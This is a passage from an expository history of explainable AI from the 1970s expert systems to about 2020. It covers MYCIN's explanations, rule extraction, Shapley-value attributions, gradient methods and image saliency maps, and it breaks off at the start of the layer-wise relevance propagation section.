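# Explainable AI from 2007 to 2020: a chronology and how the idea of explainability changed

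## What explanation meant in AI before 2007, and the terms used since

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the outputs and workings of AI systems understandable to people. The name dates from 2004, but the work goes back to the 1970s, when AI systems mostly consisted of rules that people had written. In 2007, the year Das and Rad's 2020 survey of the field begins its timeline, explainability mostly meant choosing a model that a person could read. By 2020, it mostly meant producing an explanation afterwards for a model that was unreadable to people.

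Many of the models in question are classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case, called features, and returns a score. Suppose a bank uses one to decide on loans. The features might be an applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and missed payments. The score is an estimated probability of repayment, and the bank lends if it is above 0.5. To build the function, the bank starts with an adjustable formula and a file of old loans. A training procedure then automatically changes the numbers in the formula, called parameters, until the scores fit past borrowers' repayment records.

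If the formula has one weight per feature, a loan officer can look at the four weights and see that missed payments count heavily. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, give logistic regression, a model of roughly this form, as one that analysts can understand and defend to executives, shareholders and regulators, but say that analysts can no longer do this with deep neural networks. In a neural network the features pass through successive layers of weighted sums, and a large network has millions of weights. Even if the bank prints out every weight, no single one stands for anything a lender would recognise, because income affects thousands of the intermediate sums and each sum mixes income with the other features. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, call such parameters "virtually incomprehensible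 for humans". The applicant gets only a number, such as 0.42, and Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, observe that a single number lacks context. Researchers call a model like this a black box, and they use the same term for a model that its owner keeps secret, even if it is quite simple.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

Early researchers on explanation worked with programs whose contents were already close to English. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. One of its rules was that if an organism is gram-negative and has the shape of a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

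Explanation in MYCIN began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule the program was working on in the programming language LISP. The group realised that displaying the rule in English would tell a doctor, at least in part, why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

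*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that first appeared as a paper in 1977, describes how MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism. The program looked up the rules that could settle the goal and checked their conditions. A condition with no known answer became a new goal with rules of its own, and where no rule could help, the program asked the doctor. It stored each goal in a tree, with the rule that had raised it.

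An invented pair of lending rules is enough to show what the two commands did with that tree:

- Rule 1: if the applicant's income is secure and the applicant's debts are low, the loan is safe.
- Rule 2: if the applicant has a permanent contract and has held the job for two years, the income is secure.

The goal is to find out whether the loan is safe. Rule 1 requires a secure income, so the program turns to Rule 2. The clerk has already entered that the contract is permanent, so the program asks how long the applicant has held the job. If the clerk types WHY, the program moves one step up the tree and prints Rule 2, which shows that, because the contract is permanent, two years in the job would make the income secure. A second WHY moves up another step and prints Rule 1, which shows that the safety of the loan depends on a secure income. HOW moves down the tree. If the clerk later asks how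 the program concluded that the income was secure, it prints Rule 2 and the facts that satisfied it. If the clerk asks how it established that the contract is permanent, the answer in MYCIN's wording would be "You said so", with the number of the question.

MYCIN's builders didn't have to write these answers in advance, because they built its rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template. The program could therefore translate a new rule into English as easily as an old one. It displayed the same rule it had run, so the explanation had little room to differ from the computation. When the group later surveyed 200 physicians, the physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a clinical consultation system.

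### What a trace of rules left out

William Clancey found the limits of this approach when he tried to teach with it. A tutoring program called GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, but the rules explained much less than the team had assumed. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug deposits in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN had no record of that, so a student who asked for the reason could get only the rule itself. The order of the questions was also hard to explain, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number. The team could not always fill these gaps by asking the experts,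 since physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct.

William Swartout reached much the same conclusion at MIT from his work on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout tried to answer. When one asked why the program wanted to reduce the dose temporarily, Swartout, rather than the program, explained that the patient had surgery coming up, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

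In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout argues that a program may be unable to justify its steps because it can run without the reasons for them. The digitalis program could print that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 for a patient with high calcium, but not that high calcium makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. The programmer had needed that fact to write the code, but the code worked without it. The trace also included bookkeeping steps that were more likely to confuse a doctor than to help.

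Swartout's remedy, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the advice program. It started from medical facts (high calcium and too much digitalis can cause the same dangerous rhythm) and general principles (a patient with a condition that worsens a drug's harmful effects should get less of the drug). It used these to break the goal of administering digitalis into smaller and smaller steps, and it kept the resulting tree. When a doctor asked for a justification, XPLAIN found the current step in the tree and printed the facts and the principle that had produced it. This preserved the link between the explanation and the code and added the missing reasons, but somebody had to write down the facts and principles first. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the explanations excellent but thinks they best suited the engineers who build such systems.

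Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, make that complaint about explanation facilities in general, saying that a detailed trace is much less useful to the people a system advises than it is for maintaining the system. They instead treated explanation as a separate problem, with its own knowledge and method of solution. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Wick and Thompson's system, REX, did this. REX filtered the facts that the expert system had used or inferred and matched those that remained to a high-level map of the subject. It then searched backwards from the final conclusion for a chain of steps that would support it, and wrote up the chain as a story.

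The chain in the story can differ from the one the expert system followed. Wick regards this as an advantage, because the explainer can replace a strategy that is too complicated for the user with one the user will understand. Human experts do something similar when they piece together their reasoning from partial memory and textbook knowledge. Researchers at workshops in 1988 and 1990 had argued heatedly over the broader claim that explanation is as much a primary task for an expert system as solving the problem, and most participants at a 1993 workshop supported it. MYCIN could show the reasoning it had actually used with little extra work, but a doctor who reads only a reconstructed story cannot tell how closely it matches what the program did. Nearly every method that explains a black box from outside has the same problem.

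Expert systems were by then declining, largely because much of what experts know is implicit and hard to write down as rules.

### The name, from an army training game

The abbreviation XAI comes from a computer game. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, credit its first use to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. (Swartout and colleagues had already used the adjective in the name of a 1991 framework, "Explainable Expert Systems".) The game, Full Spectrum Command, trained US Army captains to command a light infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers. The player gave orders to platoons, and the software split each order into tasks for smaller and smaller units. For example, it split an order to clear a building into securing the perimeter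 and assaulting the building, then divided the assault by floor and room.

Because so many steps separated an order from a soldier's movements, van Lent and colleagues worried that players would feel their orders had no effect, or would blame the software for their own mistakes. Explainable AI was meant to prevent this. Ideally, they wrote, it would give the user "an easily understood chain of reasoning" from the order, through the system's knowledge and inference, to the behaviour. In practice, the game kept a log, and in the review after a mission the player could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon: its mission, the mission's status, how the platoon was organised, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left. The software answered by filling in English templates from the log.

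This is MYCIN's conception of explanation in a new setting, and van Lent and colleagues cite MYCIN as a model. Their system had the same gap as MYCIN. It could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?", because the task stored the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Earlier versions had also answered questions about squads and fire teams. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep the captain's attention on the platoons and partly because the answers accurately revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. An Army evaluation in 2003 asked soldiers about the game's realism and training value, but its results did not mention the explanations, so it remained unknown whether they helped anyone.

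No part of this system had learned from data. The name was later used for trained models, and Chari and colleagues note that researchers now associate it with a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

### The terms, applied to one loan

In the bank example, an applicant has an income of £30,000, debts of £12,000, three years in the current job and no missed payments. The bank's neural network gives the applicant a score of 0.42, and the bank refuses the loan. The numbers are invented, but the terms are the ones researchers use.

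The bank could instead have used a **readable model** ("intrinsically interpretable" in the literature), which is simple enough in form to serve as its own explanation. Decision trees and short lists of rules are the usual examples. The bank's list might be: refuse anyone with two or more missed payments; otherwise lend if the income is above £40,000; otherwise lend if the debts are below £5,000; otherwise refuse. The applicant can read the list and see that the last rule applies. Length matters as much as form, since few people could follow 4,000 such rules.

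If the bank keeps the network, it needs a **post-hoc explanation**, which a separate procedure produces after training. The explanation is **local** if it covers one prediction, such as the refusal of this applicant, and **global** if it covers the model's overall behaviour, such as how much weight the network tends to give to debts across all applicants.

A common kind of local explanation is a **feature attribution**, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to the prediction. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.60. An attribution might assign −0.10 to this applicant's income, −0.12 to the debts, +0.04 to the clean payment record and nothing to the years in the job, which add up to the fall from 0.60 to 0.42. Methods calculate these numbers differently, and not all produce numbers that add up in this way.

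A **surrogate model** is a simple model that imitates a complex one. To build a global surrogate, the bank could run 10,000 applications through the network, record its decisions and fit a small decision tree to them. The tree learns to predict the network's decisions, not whether the borrowers repaid. If it agrees with the network 94% of the time, it predicts a decision the network did not make for the other 600 applicants. A local surrogate is fitted to match the network only for applicants similar to the one whose decision it explains, which is easier for a simple model.

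An explanation's **faithfulness** is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, and its **plausibility** is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other.

Beaudouin and colleagues treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, and report that data scientists prefer "interpretability" while most policy documents use "explainability". They also use "post hoc" to mean "local". It is better to keep those two terms separate, because an explanation can be one without being the other. The last line of the bank's rule list is local but not post hoc, since it explains a single refusal with no separate procedure, and the surrogate tree is post hoc but covers every applicant.

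### Dates, 2007 to 2020

Papers appear under their year of publication.

| Year | Events |
| --- | --- |
| 2007 | Rule extraction from support vector machines for credit scoring |
| 2008 | A general method for explaining single classifications |
| 2009 | Visualisation of the higher layers of a deep network |
| 2010 | Gradient-based and game-theoretic explanations of single predictions |
| 2011 | An experiment on how well people read decision tables, trees and rules |
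| 2012 | "Intelligible models" for classification and regression |
| 2013 | Intelligible models with pairwise interactions; gradient saliency maps for image networks |
| 2014 | The Bayesian Case Model |
| 2015 | Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP); the readable pneumonia model |
| 2016 | LIME; adoption of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); announcement of DARPA's XAI programme |
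| 2017 | SHAP; Grad-CAM |
| 2018 | The GDPR takes effect; "sanity checks" for saliency maps |
| 2019 | Miller's review of explanation in the social sciences; Rudin's case against black boxes; the OECD's recommendation on AI |
| 2020 | Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE); Das and Rad's survey |

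## Readable models and the first explanations of single predictions, 2007–2010

In 2007 a common name for the goal was "comprehensibility", a property of the model itself. A bank or a hospital wanted a classifier that its own staff could read and check. Banks also had a regulatory reason, because Basel II, an international accord on the capital that banks must hold, encouraged them to develop their own models for rating borrowers. According to Van Gestel, Baesens and colleagues in *Linear and non-linear credit scoring*, these models were to be "financially intuitive, easily interpretable and optimally predictive for default". But the most accurate models were often the hardest to read, so researchers looked for ways to extract something readable from them.

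### One tree out of many

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A doctor can follow it to its prediction, but its hard cut-offs often make it inaccurate. Partridge and colleagues (2006), in *Interpretability of Bayesian Decision Trees Induced from Trauma Data*, dealt with this by averaging over many trees that fit the data. The trees sometimes give different predictions, so averaging also shows how far to trust the result. This is useful in trauma care, where clinicians must decide urgently after about 20 screening tests (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2008, *Feature Selection for Bayesian Evaluation of Trauma Death Risk*). Too little treatment can leave the patient to die of shock, and too much can also kill.

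Even if each decision tree is readable, nobody can read hundreds at once. In *Confident interpretation of Bayesian decision tree ensembles for clinical applications*, Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues (2007) used the whole collection to measure confidence and then picked one tree from it for the expert to read.

The trees come from a random search. The computer repeatedly proposes a small change to a tree, such as adding a question, removing one or moving a cut-off. It accepts or rejects each change under a rule that favours trees that are more probable given the data, and the trees it visits after a warm-up period form the collection. The confidence of a verdict is the share of trees that agree on it. An earlier chapter by the same team, Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues (2006), *A Bayesian Methodology for Estimating Uncertainty of Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems*, gives the selection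 procedure:

1. Choose a confidence level, such as 99%. Find the training cases that the collection classifies correctly with at least that confidence, and keep the trees that cover the most of them.
2. Set aside the training cases that the collection gets wrong.
3. Among the trees from step 1, keep those with the fewest errors on the remaining cases.
4. Of these, take the smallest.

The usual alternative was to choose the most probable tree, but such trees tend to overfit the training data. On clinical data, the 2007 method predicted more accurately than this alternative. The chapter reports figures for another task, which was to warn when two aircraft are dangerously close. It used 2,500 radar readings, half for training and half for testing. In the first of five runs, the full collection of trees misclassified 14.3% of the test cases, and every individual tree did worse. The tree selected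 by the 2007 method did better than the most probable tree in four of the five runs.

The expert gave up some accuracy for a model that could be read, but reading it was still hard. The tree printed in the chapter has more than 40 questions, including whether the first aircraft's velocity along one axis is below −281.95. An expert could trace one pair of aircraft through the tree but would struggle to say what it does overall.

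### Rules extracted from a support vector machine

Credit scoring had a similar problem with the support vector machine (SVM), which Martens, Huysmans and colleagues called the state of the art in classification in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2008). On a chart plotting past borrowers' incomes against their debts, an SVM separates those who repaid from those who defaulted with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. The boundary can curve because the SVM uses a measure of similarity between borrowers. To classify a new applicant, the SVM adds up weighted votes from past borrowers near the boundary. With a common similarity measure, a vote counts for more if that borrower resembles the applicant. These votes would mean as little to an applicant as a neural network's weights.

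Rule extraction replaces the votes with a short set of rules that gives nearly the same answers. Trepan, a 1996 method first used on neural networks, needs only the model's outputs. The bank would train a tree on the SVM's predictions for its past borrowers and for extra, invented applicants. Using predictions instead of real outcomes also removes conflicting examples. In an example from Martens and colleagues, an SVM is 90% accurate on an artificial data set with two overlapping groups. When the researchers relabel the points with the SVM's predictions, the overlap disappears, and they can easily add 1,500 more points. They report that rules learned from data cleaned this way can be more accurate than rules learned from the original data.

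Other methods use the SVM's internal structure. SVM+Prototypes, for instance, groups the training cases into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and turns each box into a rule. Some cases then fall into two boxes whose rules contradict each other, and others fall into none. Every rule also mentions every feature, so the rules are unreadable when there are many features.

Martens and colleagues list five criteria for judging extracted rules: comprehensibility, fidelity, accuracy, scalability and generality. Fidelity is the percentage of test cases on which the rules and the SVM agree, while accuracy is how well the rules predict the real outcome. They add that researchers often leave out the last two criteria because they are hard to quantify. Comprehensibility is at least as hard to quantify. *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007),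 an earlier paper by Martens's group, calls it "a key requirement and even a regulatory recommendation" in medical diagnosis and credit scoring. The paper reports that extracted rules lost only a small percentage of the SVM's performance, and therefore ranks them at the top of the comprehensible techniques. This ranking compares accuracy and assumes that people can understand rules. In 2011 Johan Huysmans and colleagues asked people to work with decision tables, trees and rules, and found that the participants did best with the tables.

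A bank could use the extracted rules in two ways. It could make its decisions with them, which would give it a readable model. Or, as Martens and colleagues suggest, a user who found the rules and their fidelity satisfactory could keep using the SVM and regard it as sufficiently explained. This second use was already post-hoc explanation, because the rules served as a global surrogate while the SVM still made the decisions and was as unreadable as before.

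Martens and colleagues expected SVM rule extraction to become the state of the art soon. According to *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025), lenders instead turned to large collections of decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost. The paper describes much the same trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) applies post-hoc tools to a black box to find the features that matter, then trains a readable model on those alone. It reports cutting the number of features by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy.

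### Removing one feature at a time

A set of extracted rules describes the bank's policy towards everybody, but a refused applicant mainly wants to know why they were refused. Predictions from some simple models could already be explained individually. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give an example from the passenger list of the *Titanic*. Their model is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another within each class, so the logarithm of its formula splits into one part per feature. The model gives one passenger a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female accounts for the increase, while travelling third class and, to a lesser extent, being an adult lower her chance.

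The two researchers worked at the University of Ljubljana, where Kononenko and Marko Robnik-Šikonja had published a method in 2008 for producing this kind of explanation for any classifier. Part of the appeal was that a hospital could replace its model with a better one of a different type without its doctors having to learn a new form of explanation.

The 2008 method removes a feature and measures how the prediction changes. A trained model normally needs a value for every feature, so the researchers had to either retrain the model without the feature, which is slow, or run the existing model with every possible value of the feature and average the results. The bank's network gave its applicant a score of 0.42. Suppose the bank reruns it with the same income, job and payment record but with every possible level of debt, and the average score is 0.54. The applicant's actual debts then contributed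 −0.12 to the score. The bank can repeat this for each feature without knowing how the network works internally.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how explaining a prediction by hiding one value at a time can go badly wrong. The value of "1 OR 1" is 1, and it is still 1 if either input is hidden, because the other is enough. The method therefore gives both inputs a contribution of zero. A lender could run into the same problem with an applicant who has both a bankruptcy and a long record of missed payments. If either alone is enough for a refusal, the explanation would attribute the refusal to neither.

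### The Shapley value

The solution was to look at every combination of features. To divide the credit when features act together, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had considered players who earn a sum of money together, where the amount that each smaller group could earn is also known. A player's share of the total, called the Shapley value, is the amount by which the group's earnings rise when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time.

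For a prediction, the players are the applicant's feature values, and the money is the change in the model's score as more of these values become known. Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its expected score is 0.2 when neither is known, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Rise when A joins | Rise when B joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
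| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Removing one feature at a time from the full set would have given A 0.6 and B 0.4, a total of 1.0. That total is too high because of the interaction between the features. Alone, A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.1, so the remaining 0.3 of the rise appears only when both are present. Removal counts that 0.3 in full for each feature, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

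For *n* features, write *v*(*S*) for the rise in the expected score when only the features in the set *S* are known, so that *v* is zero for the empty set. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the rise when *i* joins *S*, and the first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features, that fraction is always one half.

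Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the total that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, two players who always add the same amount must receive equal shares, and a player who never adds anything must receive nothing. When two games are added together, each player's shares must also add. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that splitting every interaction equally among the features involved leads to the same formula. The formula also fixes the problem in the logic example. If each covered value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the answer is 1 is 3/4 when both are covered and 1 when either is visible. The formula splits this rise of 1/4 equally, so each value gets 1/8.

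Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as features are added, because *n* features form 2ⁿ subsets. Ten features form 1,024 subsets, and 30 form more than a billion. For each subset, the calculation must also average over the possible values of the features left out.

Sampling avoids most of this work. To estimate the contribution of income, the computer puts the features in a random order and generates a random applicant. It then combines the real and random applicants into two new ones. Both have the real values for features before income in the order and the random values for features after it, but one has the real income and the other has the random income. The difference between the model's scores for the two is one estimate, and the computer averages many of these. With 20 features and 1,000 draws for each, the model runs 40,000 times and needs no retraining. The result is approximate,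 but quadrupling the number of draws halves the typical error.

The result also depends on which artificial applicants the computer generates. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat all values of a feature as equally likely, so some applicants may combine a tiny income with enormous debts. The model's scores for these unrealistic applicants still affect the explanation. SHAP, which made Shapley values popular in XAI from 2017, builds on the same idea.

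### Explanation by gradient

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, a group based mainly in Berlin, defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the model's probability at that input. The gradient has one slope per feature, which gives the rate at which the probability changes as that feature increases slightly. If £1,000 more debt would lower the model's probability for the applicant by about 0.01, the slope for debt is about −0.01 per £1,000.

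This gradient method needs a classifier that outputs a smooth probability, but an SVM outputs only a class label. For such classifiers, Baehrens and colleagues built an approximate model that estimates the probability of a class from the labels the classifier assigns to nearby training points, giving closer points more weight. They chose the neighborhood size that made the model agree with the original classifier as often as possible. On images of handwritten 2s and 8s, the model disagreed with the SVM on only 2% of the test images. Its gradients showed which strokes to add or erase to turn a 2 into an 8.

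The main experiment concerned chemicals that cause mutations in DNA, which drug developers need to avoid. Baehrens and colleagues had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by counts of 142 molecular fragments. They trained a probabilistic classifier on 2,000 compounds and computed gradients for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew that ten of the fragments cause mutations and five protect against them. When the researchers ranked all 142 by average gradient, nine of the ten harmful fragments came near the top, and the other ranked 81st, probably because very few compounds contained it. The five protective fragments had an average rank of 138.

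The results for steroids showed why a local explanation can be useful. A fragment called an epoxide generally makes a compound more likely to cause mutations. Its gradient was positive in almost all the non-steroid compounds that contained it, but just below zero in steroids. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids, but nobody had given the model this rule, and a single global ranking would have hidden the exception. This is good evidence that the model had learned some real chemistry and that the gradients could reveal it, though it is weaker evidence for cases where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

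When Baehrens and colleagues take the gradient directly from the model, it is faithful by definition, but it shows only the effect of small changes. If an applicant's income is so high that a little more would make no difference, the gradient for income is zero, even if income is the main reason the loan was approved. The researchers acknowledge that the gradient vanishes at the centre of a cluster of similar cases, where the model is most certain. Second derivatives can sometimes show which feature matters there, but not in which direction, and they do not help where the probability is completely flat. The stand-in also gives identical explanations for any two classifiers that assign the same labels, however differently they work inside.

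The gradient method and the Ljubljana method both already gave positive and negative scores, although Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write that early local explanations gave only positive scores and that scores for and against a prediction came with newer work. Gradients remained in use for images for years, and Robnik-Šikonja (2018) names them as one of the two main bases for explaining networks that classify pictures.

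### What users needed from an explanation

Meanwhile, other researchers studied the people who receive explanations. Much of this work concerned recommender systems, the software that suggests books or films to customers. In 2007 Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff surveyed the explanations these systems gave and distinguished seven aims: transparency, scrutability (letting users tell the system it is wrong), trust, effectiveness, persuasiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. An explanation can serve one aim while undermining another, as when it persuades a customer to buy a book they will hate. As Confalonieri and colleagues point out, a company may want persuasive explanations because they make a purchase more likely, while an effective explanation helps the customer make a good decision.

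Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami (2009) compared types of explanation in a controlled study with more than 200 participants, who saw examples of a system's decisions with automatically generated explanations and then took a test of their understanding of the system. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust, while explanations of why it had *not* done something else led to less understanding, though the participants still performed adequately.

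Machine learning researchers rarely built on these findings. Baehrens and colleagues review earlier work in statistics, feature selection and expert systems, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko review explanation methods for particular kinds of classifier. Neither review mentions the recommender survey or the experiment by Lim and colleagues. Confalonieri and colleagues observe that computer scientists have mostly focused on how to generate explanations.

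One likely reason is that the two groups had different problems. Lim and colleagues already had explanations and wanted to know which ones helped, whereas someone using an SVM had no explanation to show. The usual tests in machine learning also favoured the technical work, since a researcher can quickly measure accuracy, fidelity and running time on a stored data set, but has to recruit people to measure understanding. Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe their explanations as "intuitive and useful" after experiments on artificial and real data sets, but to apply Tintarev and Masthoff's list, they would have had to say what the explanations were useful for.

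## Heat maps of what image networks respond to, 2009–2019

A list of scores, such as −0.12 for debts, can explain a loan decision because a lender knows what debts are. The features of a photograph are the brightness values of its pixels, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, which would give too many scores to read in a table. A heat map, also called a saliency map, shows the scores as colours drawn over the photograph, so anyone can see whether the high ones fall on, for example, a dog or the grass around it.

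Most of the image classifiers that researchers explained in this way were convolutional networks. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and typically replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its inputs from one small patch of the layer's input, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, to every patch. The activations of one filter form a grid, or feature map, that shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Max-pooling layers shrink this grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layer gives a score for each class, such as "dog" or "horse".

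These networks became dominant after a 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Competitors had 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if a program's five best guesses did not include the correct label. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, report that the network built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. They complain that there was little insight into why it did so well, without which "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". Like the first users of MYCIN's RULE command, they wanted explanations mainly to improve the system.

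### The input that excites a unit most

Work on this problem had started before the competition. The first layer of a network is easy to display, because its weights apply directly to pixels and form small images of edges or pen strokes. The weights of higher layers apply to the activations of other units, so they can't be displayed this way. Researchers could instead collect the images that activated a unit most strongly, but they then had to guess what those images had in common.

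Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, instead had the computer construct an ideal image for the unit. If *h*(*x*) is the unit's activation for an image *x*, they looked for

*x*\* = arg max *h*(*x*), over all images with ‖*x*‖ = ρ.

Activation maximization searches for an image that produces the highest activation in a chosen unit of the network, while keeping the overall size of the pixel values fixed. Without this limit, the computer could often increase the activation just by raising the contrast. The search starts from random pixels. The computer calculates the gradient of the activation, moves all the pixels a short way in the direction that increases it, and rescales the pixel values to the fixed overall size. It repeats these steps until the activation stops rising. Training uses gradients in much the same way, but changes the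 weights instead of the images.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on networks trained on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits and on 100,000 small patches of natural scenes. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit. For units in the third layer, most of the starting points led to roughly the same ideal image, though each unit could easily have had many. The image found for one unit also did not strongly activate many of the others.

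Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the class scores of an ImageNet network. They maximised *S*(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖², where *S*(*I*) is the score of a class for the image *I* and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They used the score rather than the probability because the computer can raise the probability of "dog" just by making every other class less likely. The resulting images showed several aspects of a class at once. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added constraints that made such images easier to recognise, and researchers developed the approach much further after 2017. When a constraint makes an image look more natural, part of the image's appearance comes from the researcher's choice of constraint.

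An ideal image is a global explanation because it does not concern any particular photograph. It shows only what makes a unit respond most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus object that it does not show which variations the unit tolerates, such as whether a unit that responds to dogs' faces still responds when the dog turns its head.

### Deconvolution and occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus started from real photographs and traced a single activation back to the pixels that had caused it. Their method, deconvolution, uses the network's own operations in reverse:

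1. Run a photograph through the network. At each pooling step, record which position held the largest value.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting the value back in the recorded position.
4. Set any negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's filters in flipped form, which gives a pattern in the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the pattern reaches the pixels.

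The result resembles a fragment of the photograph in which the parts that activated the unit stand out. For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus displayed reconstructions of the nine strongest activations next to the original patches. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. The nine patches for one fifth-layer feature map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

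The pictures also exposed faults in Krizhevsky's design. The first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail, and the second contained artefacts because the first-layer filters moved across the image in steps of four pixels. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and the steps from four pixels to two, which lowered the error rate of a single network from 18.2% to 16.5%. This improvement is good evidence that the pictures were useful to engineers, whether or not they would have satisfied other people.

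The same paper introduced a simpler test, occlusion, which needs no access to the network's interior. The researcher slides a grey square across the photograph and records the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In another example, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on a car, but the classification depended more on the wheel. A unit can therefore respond strongly to something that has little effect on the answer.

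Occlusion resembles the 2008 Ljubljana method, which removes one feature at a time. Both underestimate the importance of features that can substitute for each other, such as a car's two wheels.

### Gradient saliency

Occlusion requires a separate run of the network for every position of the square. Simonyan and colleagues obtained a whole heat map from a single backward pass. For a photograph *I*₀, they computed

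*w* = ∂*S*/∂*I*, evaluated at *I*₀,

which has one slope for each colour value of each pixel. The heat map shows the size of the slope, ignoring its sign, and takes the largest of a pixel's three colour values. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. This is the gradient explanation that Baehrens and colleagues had used for chemicals, applied to pixels, and Simonyan and colleagues cite them for it. They also showed that deconvolution is almost the same calculation. The two differ mainly in how they treat the units' cut-off at zero: the gradient passes back through a unit if its activation was positive on the way up, whereas deconvolution blocks any signal that is negative on the way down.

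Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps indirectly, by using them to find objects. They drew a box around the object each map suggested and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on images with the objects' positions marked, while they had trained only on class labels. So the bright pixels tended to lie on the object. This is reassuring about the network, but it can't show that the maps are faithful, because if a network relied on the background, a faithful map should miss the object.

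As with loans and chemicals, a gradient shows only which small changes would make the picture look more or less like a dog to the network, while a user is likely to ask why the network called it a dog.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, addressed the user's question directly. Their method, LRP, divides the score itself among the pixels, so that

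*f*(*x*) = Σ *R*ₚ,

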